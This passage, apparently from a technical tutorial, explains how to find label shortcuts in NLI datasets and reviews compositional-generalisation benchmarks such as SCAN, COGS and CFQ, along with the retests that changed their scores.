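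A low partial-input score does not clear a dataset either, because a shortcut may combine several parts of the input. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
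| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word predicts the label on its own. A model given both code words can score 100% without using the meaning of either sentence.

They found a milder version in SNLI itself. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had been getting wrong. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and only the word "camera" from the premise, the model correctly answered contradiction. Similar training captions described children smiling at a camera.

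This limits what a dataset's designers can conclude from a failed baseline. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. These scores support the claim that those models found no useful cue in the hypothesis, but not the paper's conclusion that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts and requires reasoning over both sentences.

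### Counting words and labels

Partial-input baselines show which part of the input contains a clue, but not what the clue is. Counting can identify it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the assumption that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry information about the label. With three equally common labels, each should go with about a third of a word's occurrences. Their test measures the departure from that share:

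z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a particular label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information.

Suppose a word occurs 200 times, 150 of them in contradictions. Then p̂ is 0.75 and p₀ is 1/3. The denominator is √((1/3 × 2/3)/200) = 0.0333, so z = 0.4167/0.0333 = 12.5. The proportion of the word's occurrences that are in contradictions is 12.5 standard deviations above the expected 1/3.

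A tester who checks every word needs a strict threshold, because at the 1% significance level chance alone would flag about 280 of SNLI's 28,000 words for any one label. Gardner and colleagues divide the significance level by the number of words, which raises the required z-statistic from 2.3 to about 5.

Earlier work, including that of Gururangan and colleagues, ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for balanced labels is log(p̂/p₀). Three invented words show the difference:

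| Occurrences | With the label | Share | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 1.10 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 150 | 75% | 0.81 | 12.5 |
| 20,000 | 7,200 | 36% | 0.08 | 8.0 |

PMI ranks the first word highest, although all three of its occurrences would have that label by chance once in 27 times. Researchers therefore smooth the counts or ignore rare words. The z-test does not flag the first word but does flag the third, which PMI would rank near the bottom. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z-scores for the neutral label.

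Such mild cues do seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. Its average probability for the label associated with the word was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for high-z words than for low-z words. One-word inputs are very unlike ordinary sentence pairs, so the experiment does not show how much these associations matter in normal use.

A high z means that an association is unlikely to be chance, but the word may still be a poor shortcut. For example, guessing the label from the third word in the table would be right only 36% of the time. At a fixed share, z doubles when the number of occurrences quadruples, so a large dataset will have many flagged words, and collecting more data in the same way will not remove them. To rank candidate shortcuts, a tester should also consider the share and how many examples the cue covers. *CKBP v2*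 (2023) applied the test to a commonsense dataset and flagged 83 of 3,852 words, but judged them too infrequent to do much harm.

The tester must also decide whether the assumption fits the task. For example, "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones. Gardner and colleagues count that link as spurious if the goal is to test understanding, because a competent reader would not judge a review by one word. But they accept that using the link helps a system whose only job is to sort reviews.

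### Length and other confounds

Some cues are properties of the whole text, such as its length. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that transformers readily exploit length when it differs between classes. Two easy ways to check for this cue are to compare text lengths across classes and to train a classifier on length alone.

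Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found a large difference in a collection of Urdu news, where fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. A model trained on it did well on an i.i.d. test. On a second collection, with equal numbers of fake and real articles and an average of 160 to 170 words in both classes, it called 99.7% of the articles fake. That is what a model that treats long articles as fake would do. (Haroon gives the macro F1 score, an average over the two classes, as 0.005. With an accuracy of 50.1%, it should be about 0.34, and 0.005 fits the score for the "real" class alone.)

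The collections also differ in topic and source, so the collapse does not prove that length was the cause. Haroon cut every article in the first collection to 50 words, which lowered the i.i.d. score only from 0.929 to 0.922. This small drop does not show whether the model had relied on length, because it could have switched to using the articles' content, and many fake articles would still be longer than the average real one.

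Haroon extends the explanation to English news and to sarcasm, where it is less convincing. The English model received only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of articles that averaged 1,127, so its input contained little of the difference in length. Haroon suggests a better candidate for one of the English collections. Every real article in it came from Reuters, so a model could learn to recognise the publisher. In the sarcasm experiment, length could not have helped the model predict the label, because the training tweets averaged 13.8 words if ironic and 13.7 if not. The test posts were much longer, but a property becomes a shortcut only if it correlates with the label in training. Haroon also contradicts himself about this run, reporting a near-zero score in one place and saying in another that a technical error stopped it from finishing.

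### Automatic discovery with causal checks

Word counts and length checks cover only the features that a tester decides to count. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model suggest the features, then tested whether a trained classifier depended on them. They applied the method to MultiNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI, in four steps:

1. **Propose.** The language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates.
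2. **Filter.** The system repairs faulty code, merges duplicates and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one portion of the data and again in another. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the top ten.
3. **Screen.** For each pattern, the system looks at examples that contain it but have a different label, and checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label there unusually often. All ten passed.
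4. **Intervene.** A language model edits the pattern out of an example while trying to preserve the correct answer, and a second model checks the edit. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably, the pattern counts as verified.

The last step checks whether a model uses the cues found in the data. Nine of the ten patterns passed this check for the classifier BERT and six for RoBERTa, which did not reliably depend on three contradiction cues that BERT used. The largest effect came from words shared between premise and hypothesis. Removing this cue lowered the predicted probability of entailment by about 15 percentage points. The HANS test set targets the same cue, which no hypothesis-only baseline could find.

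The pattern with the strongest statistical association failed verification for both classifiers. It paired a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis, and was associated with ten times higher odds of contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that classifiers don't necessarily use a pattern that is strongly associated with a label. But removing the pattern still shifted predictions by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some verified patterns did. It occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so it may have been too rare to verify.

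None of the 13 sentiment-word patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test on film reviews passed. They expected this, because such words express what the classifier should detect. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because an edit that removes "excellent" but keeps the review positive may add another word of praise. Even a classifier that only counted positive words would then hardly change its answer.

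Of 100 edits checked, 94 preserved the correct label. Removing a pattern can also change other properties of the sentence, and the system often removes several patterns together, so the measured effect may overstate any one pattern's contribution.

The system can find only patterns that can be written as a line of code, which rules out most cues of topic or style. It can also miss simple patterns. On a dataset of toxic online comments, it recovered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, including religious and racial groups, but not "male" or "female". On one part of a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of its 95 candidates passed the statistical filter. Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether that part had no surface cues or had cues that their code could not express.

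## Holding out combinations to test sequence-to-sequence models

The star and moon pictures had only two held-out combinations. A sequence-to-sequence task can have thousands of combinations, so the tester has to decide which ones to keep out of training. This choice can matter more than the choice of network. On one small artificial language, recurrent networks scored from 1% to almost 100%, depending on which combinations their training data lacked.

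### The SCAN commands

That language is SCAN, in which Lake and Baroni gave every command exactly one correct sequence of actions. It has 13 words and six actions: walk, look, run, jump, turn left and turn right. A few rules determine every answer:

- "Jump left" means turn left, then jump.
- "Jump opposite left" means turn left twice, then jump.
- "Jump around left" means turn left and jump, four times over.
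- "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase before them.
- "X and y" means do x, then y. "X after y" means do y, then x.

In the grammar, each of the four verbs can stand alone or take one of six directions (left, right, opposite left, opposite right, around left, around right), which makes 28 phrases. "Turn" always needs a direction, so it adds six more. Each of these 34 phrases can occur once, twice or thrice, which makes 102. A command is one of these 102 phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

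The grid shows a few of the verbs' contexts, with "turn left" treated as a verb. The letters J, T and A mark cells that the "jump", "turn left" and "around right" splits remove from training. A dash marks a phrase that SCAN does not allow.

| Context | walk | run | look | jump | turn left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alone | | | | | |
| … twice | | | | J | T |
| … and look | | | | J | T |
| … right | | | | J | – |
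| … around left | | | | J | – |
| … around right | A | A | A | J, A | – |

The "jump" split holds out every cell in one column of the grid except the top one, and the "around right" split holds out a whole row. A random split holds out a fifth of all commands, regardless of their place in the grid. Lake and Baroni also split the commands by length, training on those that need up to 22 actions and testing on those that need 24 to 48.

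They tested recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, in 180 configurations and trained each one five times. The table gives the average accuracy of the best configuration in each experiment. An answer counted as correct only if every action was right.

| Split | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 4,180 | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences | 3,920 | 20.8% |
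| "Turn left" trained only alone | 1,208 | 90.3% |
| "Jump" trained only alone | 7,706 | 1.2% |

These scores, like the others in this section, are out of date because later models do far better. *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) describes a model that inferred a grammar that solves SCAN.

The random split is an i.i.d. test, and the networks needed surprisingly little data to do well on it. Lake and Baroni varied the combinatorial coverage, the share of possible combinations that the training data contains. The LSTM that did best across all the experiments scored about 5% after training on 1% of the commands, 54% after 2% and 93% after 4%. But even with 2% coverage, every test phrase without an "and" or "after" had also occurred in training, eight times on average, so the network mostly had to join two familiar phrases.

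On longer sequences, the networks succeeded almost exclusively at the shortest of the new lengths, and accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. The LSTM also succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words. In training, sequences of 20 or more actions had always come from commands of that length, whereas a test command like "jump around left thrice" has only four words but requires 24 actions. To check whether the networks were simply stopping too early, Lake and Baroni forced them to produce the correct number of actions. This raised the LSTM's score from 13.8% to 23.6% and the best network's from 20.8% to 60.2%, so early stopping was only part of the problem.

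### Why "turn left" succeeded and "jump" failed

"Turn left" and "jump" each appeared in training only on their own, repeated often enough to make up about 10% of the training examples, while the other verbs appeared in every context. A network trained without "turn left twice" still produces the left-turn action often during training, because "walk left" and "run around left" require it. It produces the jump action only in response to the single word "jump", so it isn't trained to use that action as part of a longer sequence.

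The networks scored well on "turn left" but still made some strange errors. Lake and Baroni examined the LSTM run with the median score and found 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the first command would almost certainly understand the second, so a network can score 90% or more without having learned the rule.

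In the "jump" experiment, the median run got only two commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice", both of which begin with a plain jump. To find out why the rest failed, Lake and Baroni examined the list of numbers the network uses to represent a command after reading it. They compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The nearest neighbours of "run" were "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65). The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, hardly closer than "turn right" at 0.12. "Run twice" was close to "look twice" (0.72), while the nearest command to "jump twice" was "walk and walk" (0.19). The network had not represented "jump" as a verb like the others, so it did not apply what it had learned about "run twice" to "jump twice".

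This explains the failure but does not identify the rule the network followed instead. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's results are evidence against simple memorisation, at least for the LSTM without attention.

Lake and Baroni found a similar weakness in translation. They trained a network on 10,000 short English–French sentence pairs, plus 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with the translation "je suis daxiste". They tested "daxy" in eight other constructions, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy", which the network had seen with 22 different predicates on average. It translated only "he is daxy" correctly. With "tired", which had appeared in 80 constructions, it translated all eight correctly, although only one of the eight had occurred with "tired" in training. Because the test used one invented word and eight sentences, it shows that the problem can occur outside SCAN but not how common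 it is.

### Is "jump" a fair test?

A network's failure on "jump twice" may reflect a reasonable inference. Baroni points out that a learner who encounters "jump" only in isolation could infer that it is a different kind of word from "walk" and "run", and so not use it in the same contexts. English has words like this, such as "hello", which speakers don't expect to hear in a phrase like "hello around left".

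Lake and Baroni had anticipated part of this objection and added a few composed "jump" commands to the training data. With eight added commands, the best network from the original experiment scored 38.3% on the remaining "jump" commands. It scored 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. Eight examples are enough to show that "jump" combines with other words, yet the network trained on eight still failed on most of the new combinations, so a lack of evidence about the word's type can't be the whole explanation. The gradual rise also suggests that the network was accumulating evidence about particular contexts, because a learner that recognised "jump" as an ordinary verb and applied its existing rules would have improved all at once. Still, 32 commands are only 0.4% of those in the original test, so the network generalised a great deal from very few examples.

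In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula, Baroni and Lake concede that the "jump" failure may have less to do with compositionality than with learning a good representation of a new word. They address this objection more directly by holding out new combinations of familiar words. In the main split, "around right" never appears in training, though "walk right", "walk around left" and "walk opposite right" do. "Left" and "right" behave as mirror images in all other commands, so although the training data cannot strictly rule out an exception for "around right", nothing in it suggests one.

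Loula and colleagues used the LSTM that had done best overall on the original splits, and compared four versions of the test:

| Phrases kept out of training | Commands in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | 1,173 | 98.4% |
| any verb + "right" | 4,476 | 23.5% |
| any verb + "opposite right" | 4,476 | 47.6% |
| any verb + "around right" | 4,476 | 2.5% |

The top and bottom rows differ only in whether the network had seen "around right" with other verbs. A network that had seen the phrase could extend it to "jump" almost perfectly, but one that hadn't could not build it from "around" and "right". In one case, the LSTM handled "jump right after walk around right" correctly but turned left on one of the four turns when given "walk around right" alone.

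The second row helps rule out length as the only problem, because "run right" is shorter than the "run opposite right" that the network had already learned. Length probably does matter, though, since the network did much better on "opposite right", which takes two turns, than on "around right", which takes four. The "opposite right" score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.7 points.

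Loula and colleagues then measured how many training examples the network needed. Adding about 1,100 commands with "look around right" made it almost perfect on "jump around right", so examples with one verb were enough for it to use the phrase with another. As with "jump", the improvement was gradual. The network scored about 70% with only 64 of those commands, and its score kept rising until they had added 512.

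### A network that does better without learning the rules

A network can also fall between learning the rules and failing almost completely. In *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, Dessì and Baroni (2019) trained a convolutional network on the same splits. It averaged 69.2% on "jump" and 56.7% on "around right", compared with at most 12.5% and 2.5% for recurrent networks. On longer action sequences, however, it scored close to zero, because it had learned a separate marker for each position and had none for positions beyond those in training.

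The two high scores somewhat overstate typical performance, because Dessì and Baroni tried about 2,500 configurations and each score comes from the one that did best on that split. The configuration that did best across all the splits scored 60.7% on "jump" and 53.3% on "around right", still far above the recurrent networks.

Dessì and Baroni tested whether the network scored 69.2% because it had learned some rules, such as the one for "twice", but not others, such as the one for "thrice". They calculated the error rate for every word in the commands. If the network had missed the rule for "thrice", errors should have clustered in commands with that word, but the rates were similar for all words. They also found pairs of commands that differed in a single verb, where the network got one right and the other wrong. It carried out "jump left after walk" but left out the jump in "jump left after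 run". In the other split, it carried out "run around right" but stopped too early on "walk around right". The swapped verbs play identical roles in SCAN, so no rule about verbs could produce this pattern.

Checking such pairs takes little effort and works for any test with some interchangeable parts. A systematic solution has to treat both members of a pair alike, whatever its overall accuracy.

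### Holding out grammatical roles

SCAN has no nouns, no passives and no nested clauses, so success on it may say little about ordinary language. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, applied the same method to a larger piece of English. The network reads a sentence and writes its meaning as a logical formula. For "A cat smiled", the formula is

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁),

which means that there is a cat, x₁, and a smiling event, x₂, whose agent is the cat. The numbers are the words' positions in the sentence, counted from zero.

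Kim and Linzen held out combinations of words and grammatical roles. For example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and in the test as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". In another case, the noun stays the subject but its role in the event changes. In training, "cobra" is always an agent, something that acts, as in "A cobra helped a dog". In the test sentence "The cobra froze", freezing happens to the cobra, so a network that had learned to label cobras as agents would get it wrong.

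COGS has 21 cases like these, with 1,000 test sentences each. In the 18 lexical cases, a familiar word is used in a familiar structure where it did not appear in training. In the three structural cases, the sentence structure itself is new. One uses phrases like "the cake on the plate" as subjects, though training includes them only as objects. The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than in training.

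All the networks scored between 96% and 99% on an i.i.d. test. On the held-out combinations, a Transformer averaged 35%, an LSTM 32% and a bidirectional LSTM 16%. The held-out scores also varied between random seeds, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points, while the i.i.d. scores hardly varied.

The average hides large differences between the cases. Every run of the Transformer scored close to 100% on turning active verbs into passives, while all the networks scored at or near zero on the structural cases. A network that solved every lexical case and no structural one would score 86%, which could easily be mistaken for general competence. Showing each new word in 100 training sentences instead of one significantly raised the lexical scores, but this can't be done for the structural cases, because no particular word in them is new. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*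 (2022) describes lexical generalisation in COGS as learning to fill fixed templates. On that view, only the structural cases test whether a network can build a meaning it has no template for.

Each gap in COGS has a linguistic description, so a failure shows which ability is missing. Many of the gaps also correspond to something people are known to do. For example, children as young as 20 months can use a noun in a role in which they have not heard it. But the network has to express the meaning in one particular notation, and Kim and Linzen counted a formula as wrong unless it exactly matched the expected one. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of this notation that strongly affect scores, and argues that they cast doubt on COGS as a test of meaning.

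Kim and Linzen had checked whether the numbering was a problem of this kind. Deeper nesting makes sentences longer, so the correct formulas contain numbers that the network has rarely or never written. But in only 0.5% of the errors on deeper nesting was the formula correct apart from its numbers. In 90.3%, the network had stopped too early. The numbering therefore probably did not cause the errors, but these figures don't show whether the networks had trouble with the nesting or just with long outputs.

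### Maximising the number of new combinations

In SCAN and COGS, researchers chose by hand which combinations to leave out of training, so the results depend on their intuitions about what is hard. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) used a calculation to choose the split instead. They call the basic parts of an example atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. In their view, a good split keeps the distribution of atoms nearly the same in training and test but makes the distribution of compounds as different as possible.

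To measure the difference between two distributions, they use the Chernoff coefficient,

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ p_k^α · q_k^(1−α),

where p_k is the share of item k in the training data and q_k its share in the test data. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Divergence is 1 minus the coefficient, with α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds.

Suppose the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set contains "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Each question type, verb and name appears equally often in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. If only pairings of question type and verb count as compounds, the sets share none, so the compound divergence is 1.

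Now suppose that each set contains a few questions of the other's kind:

| Compound | Share of training | Share of test |
|---|---|---|
| who + direct | 45% | 5% |
| did + produce | 45% | 5% |
| who + produce | 5% | 45% |
| did + direct | 5% | 45% |

The atom divergence is still 0, because in both sets each verb makes up half of the verbs and each question type half of the question types. For compounds, each of the top two rows contributes 0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9 = 0.06, and each of the bottom two contributes 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9 = 0.36. The coefficient is about 0.85, so the compound divergence is only 0.15. With α = 0.5, it would have been 0.40. The low α reflects a judgment that whether a compound occurs in training at all matters much more than how often it does, so a compound with even a small share in training counts as mostly familiar.

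Keysers and colleagues applied this method to their own dataset, CFQ, which contains 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. The network has to translate each question into a database query. Because a set of rules generated the questions, they could treat each rule as an atom and each combination of rules as a compound. Their algorithm starts with empty training and test sets. It adds examples one at a time, choosing those that keep the two divergences closest to the target values, and sometimes removes one. The resulting splits had a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of at most 0.02.

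| | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

The Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly. Keysers and colleagues tuned all three networks on a random split, because tuning on the new kind of test would have leaked information about it.

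They also made splits with intermediate divergences, and accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length accounted for only 11% to 22%. One question that every network got wrong in every run was "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films. The training set had 1,432 questions with two joined verbs and 909 with two joined objects, but none with both. One wrong answer lacked the condition that the director had edited M1.

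Among older tests, the "jump" split has an atom divergence of 0.08, four times the limit that Keysers and colleagues set for their own splits, because "jump" is much rarer in training than in the test. This supports the objection that the split tests both a little-practised word and new combinations. But networks did well on the "turn left" split, which has an atom divergence of 0.07, so atom divergence alone does not explain their failure on "jump".

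The method tests many kinds of new combination at once, without requiring testers to guess which will be difficult. It also extends to data not generated from rules. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) applies it to such data by taking the atoms and compounds from the structure of the correct outputs, and requires only that every atom occur at least once in training.

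Kim and Linzen object that a maximum-divergence split may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. Keysers and colleagues show that random samples from their training and test sets are hard to tell apart by eye. This is a drawback for someone looking for a particular shortcut. A network that fails on such a split has trouble with new combinations, but the tester must read through the errors to find out which ones, whereas with a failure on "around right" the tester already knows the combination.

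### Separate tests for separate abilities

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers disagree about whether networks are compositional partly because they define the word differently. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish five meanings and design a test for each. The tests use an artificial language of instructions for editing strings of letters. "Repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C, "echo A B C" gives A B C C, and instructions can be nested.

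- **Systematicity.** Can the network combine two instructions that it has never seen together? Hupkes and colleagues kept four pairs, such as "swap repeat", out of training.
- **Productivity.** Can it handle longer inputs? Training stopped at eight instructions, and the test started at nine.
- **Substitutivity.** Does it treat synonyms alike? The researchers gave four instructions a second name and checked whether swapping the names changed the output.
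- **Localism.** Does it work out the inner parts first? They had the network solve the innermost instruction, put its answer back into the input, and continued until nothing was left to solve. They then compared the result with the network's answer to the whole input.
- **Overgeneralisation.** Does it prefer rules to exceptions? They planted a few examples in which a pair of instructions had an irregular meaning, and recorded how often the network gave the regular answer during training.

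The substitutivity and localism scores measure consistency, the share of cases in which a network gives the same answer twice, whether or not the answer is correct. The overgeneralisation score is the highest share of exceptions that the network treated as regular at any point in training. The other scores measure accuracy.

| | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary i.i.d. test | 79% | 85% | 92% |
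| Systematicity | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity, both names common | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, new name rare | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | 68% | 79% | 88% |

Hupkes and colleagues had designed the language so that a high score on the ordinary test should require systematic recombination, so the drop of 20 to 29 points on the four held-out pairs surprised them. One explanation they suggest is that the networks treated common pairs of instructions as single units. Such a network would do well on pairs it had seen in training but struggle with new ones. This is a shortcut like the position rule for stars and moons, and the ordinary test didn't reveal it for the same reason.

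The networks' rankings can also differ from test to test. The Transformer scored highest on most of the tests, but the convolutional network was the most consistent on localism, perhaps because its filters process short stretches of the input. The researchers warn against generalizing such results to the architectures themselves, because they trained each one with a single set of settings.

Two correct answers always match, so the Transformer's 90% consistency for rare synonyms mainly shows that it had learned both names. Among the pairs where at least one answer was wrong, its two answers matched only 34% of the time, and the other networks' answers matched 14% of the time or less. If the Transformer had treated the names as synonyms, it would have made the same mistakes with both.

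The overgeneralisation test is unusual because it detects rule learning through errors on training examples. At the peak of overgeneralisation, the Transformer gave the regular answer to 88% of the exceptions, although the training data contained only irregular answers for them. This is good evidence that it had learned something like the rule by then. But when the exceptions were five times as common, all three networks learned them with hardly any overgeneralisation.

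The localism test exposed a more specific shortcut. Hupkes and colleagues read 100 errors from each architecture and found that many occurred when an intermediate answer had more than five letters. In training, no instruction had been given a longer string directly. They then tested each instruction alone on strings of increasing length. All three architectures were almost perfect up to five letters, but the LSTM's accuracy fell to zero at six. It seems to have learned separate procedures for strings of two, three, four and five letters rather than a general procedure for copying a string.

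## Retesting after a change of architecture, data or training

A model's failure on a test depends jointly on its architecture, training data, training procedure and the way its answers are scored. The score alone does not show which of these caused the failure. Testers can learn more by changing one of them and repeating the test. If the score rises sharply, what they changed was at least part of the cause. Such retests have overturned several of the low scores on SCAN and COGS, though some of the gains came from making the task easier.

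### Knowing when to stop

In SCAN's length test, networks train on sequences of up to 22 actions and must then produce longer ones. A sequence-to-sequence model normally marks the end of its output with a special symbol, so it has to learn both what to write and when to stop. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* by removing the end symbol from the training data and cutting each answer off at the correct length.

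They also raised the limit on training length, because a limit of 22 actions excludes phrases like "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions on its own. About 80% of the test commands contain such a phrase. A higher limit puts some of these phrases into the training data.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, changed how a Transformer keeps track of word order. The usual method adds a signal for each word's absolute position, such as "25th", so a network trained on short sequences has never used the signals for later positions. They used relative encodings instead, which represent only the distance between two words. The table gives the accuracy of both groups' models in per cent, by the length of the longest action sequence in training.

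| Model | 22 | 25 | 26 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, usual training | 16 | 26 | 61 | 60 |
| LSTM, correct length supplied | 18 | 47 | 71 | 80 |
| LSTM, no end symbol, correct length supplied | 61 | 54 | 83 | 90 |
| Transformer, usual training | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Transformer, correct length supplied | 53 | 69 | 76 | 78 |
| Transformer, no end symbol, correct length supplied | 58 | 67 | 82 | 89 |
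| Transformer, relative positions | 20 | 31 | 61 | 100 |
| Universal Transformer, relative positions | 20 | 71 | 100 | 100 |

At the original limit of 22, supplying the correct length raised the Transformer's score from 0% to 53%, so its main problem was stopping at the wrong point. Supplying the length barely helped the LSTM, which improved only when the end symbol was also removed from training. Learning to predict the end had apparently made the LSTM's output worse. Newman and colleagues found that once the LSTM favored the end symbol, its internal state stopped changing much, and it tended to repeat its last action or add unrelated ones.

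The scores with the length supplied somewhat overstate what the model learned. Newman and colleagues report that the LSTM trained without an end symbol succeeded by repeating its last few actions when necessary. That is enough for "walk around left thrice" if the evaluator cuts the sequence off after 24 actions. Removing the end symbol also brought no consistent gain in German–English translation, perhaps because ordinary sentences contain subtler clues to their length than SCAN's artificial language does.

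The models with relative positions had to predict where to stop without such help. With a limit of 22, they scored 20%, which is about the share of test commands without the missing type of phrase. This suggests that relative positions solved the length problem but not the problem of new combinations. Csordás and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the low scores at limits of 22 to 25.

### When to stop training

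Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer on COGS with early stopping, ending training once results on an i.i.d. validation set stopped improving. The model scored 35% on the held-out combinations. Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, and the score rose to 65%, so almost half of the original errors came from ending training too soon. A different learning rate and a few other adjustments raised the score to 81%.

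The i.i.d. validation set could not have revealed this, because the networks had already reached nearly 100% on it. Csordás and colleagues also compared three ways of scaling the numbers that represent words and positions. All three scored 100% on the i.i.d. set but 62%, 78% and 80% on the held-out combinations.

Longer training also helped on the string-editing language of Hupkes and colleagues. A Transformer's score on the held-out pairs of instructions rose from 72% to 87% when it was trained for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25. A Universal Transformer with relative positions reached 96%. On CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, however, none of the architectures Csordás and colleagues tried made a real difference. The average was 19% before and 20% after.

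COGS has no validation set of held-out combinations, so Csordás and colleagues had to examine the test set to discover the effect of early stopping. Choosing settings this way risks fitting them to the test. Csordás and colleagues recommend that datasets include two sets of held-out examples, one for choosing settings and a harder one for the final score. They also advise choosing settings by accuracy on the held-out examples rather than by loss. On CFQ and COGS, the loss on new combinations rose while accuracy improved, because the loss grew more on the wrong answers than it fell on the right ones.

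### Changing the form of the answer

A network may represent a sentence's meaning correctly but fail to produce the required formula. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) tested this on the COGS benchmark. The network attached five labels to each word of the sentence, such as its role and the word it depends on, and an ordinary program assembled the formula from these labels.

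The best score rose from about 50% or a little more with written formulas to 78.4% with labels. On the structural cases, which had been almost entirely unsolved, the network with labels scored 30% when phrases like "the cake on the plate" were subjects, and 68% and 23% on the two kinds of deeper nesting. It was unclear from Kim and Linzen's error counts whether networks had trouble with the nesting or just with long outputs. These results suggest that writing the output was a large part of the problem but not all of it. The labels also helped the network somewhat because attaching them to the words fixes the length of the answer.

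Ontañón and colleagues made the equivalent change on CFQ for questions such as "Who directed and acted in M1 and M2?". The usual query lists all four pairings of verb and film. They had the network output the list of verbs and the list of films once each, and a program expanded them into the pairings. Accuracy on one of the maximum-divergence splits rose from about 30% to as much as 55.5%.

Ontañón and colleagues varied the Transformer architecture and tested it on twelve datasets. Average accuracy rose from 13.7% for a standard small Transformer to 52.7% for the best combination of changes, which included relative position encodings and using the same weights in every layer. No version scored above 2% on SCAN's "jump" test. They attribute this to the difficulty of handling a word that occurs only once or a few times in training, which suggests that the problem lies in the training data.

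### More verbs in SCAN

In the original "jump" split, a network has only three other verbs, "walk", "run" and "look", from which to learn how verbs behave. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added invented verbs that follow the same rules. They removed other commands to keep the training set from growing, left the test set unchanged and still showed "jump" only once, on its own. As the number of verbs rose, the accuracy of both LSTMs and Transformers went from close to zero to nearly perfect.

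So these networks can apply their rules to a verb they have seen once, if the training data contains enough evidence that verbs form a class. Patel and colleagues found that the list of numbers representing "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as the vocabulary grew. In Lake and Baroni's network, which had failed, the numbers for "jump" did not resemble those of any other verb.

Further experiments narrowed down the cause:

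- **A familiar action.** Patel and colleagues went back to the original verbs but made "jump" mean the walking action. A Transformer then scored almost 100%, though the word "jump" was as rare as before. This supports Lake and Baroni's explanation of why "turn left" was easy, that the network had practised the action in other commands.
- **Uneven examples.** When most of the added verbs occurred in only one composed command each, the networks struggled. They need to see many verbs in several contexts.
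- **Larger networks.** Bigger models generally did worse on "jump", although all of them were nearly perfect on a random split. They may have had more room to memorise.

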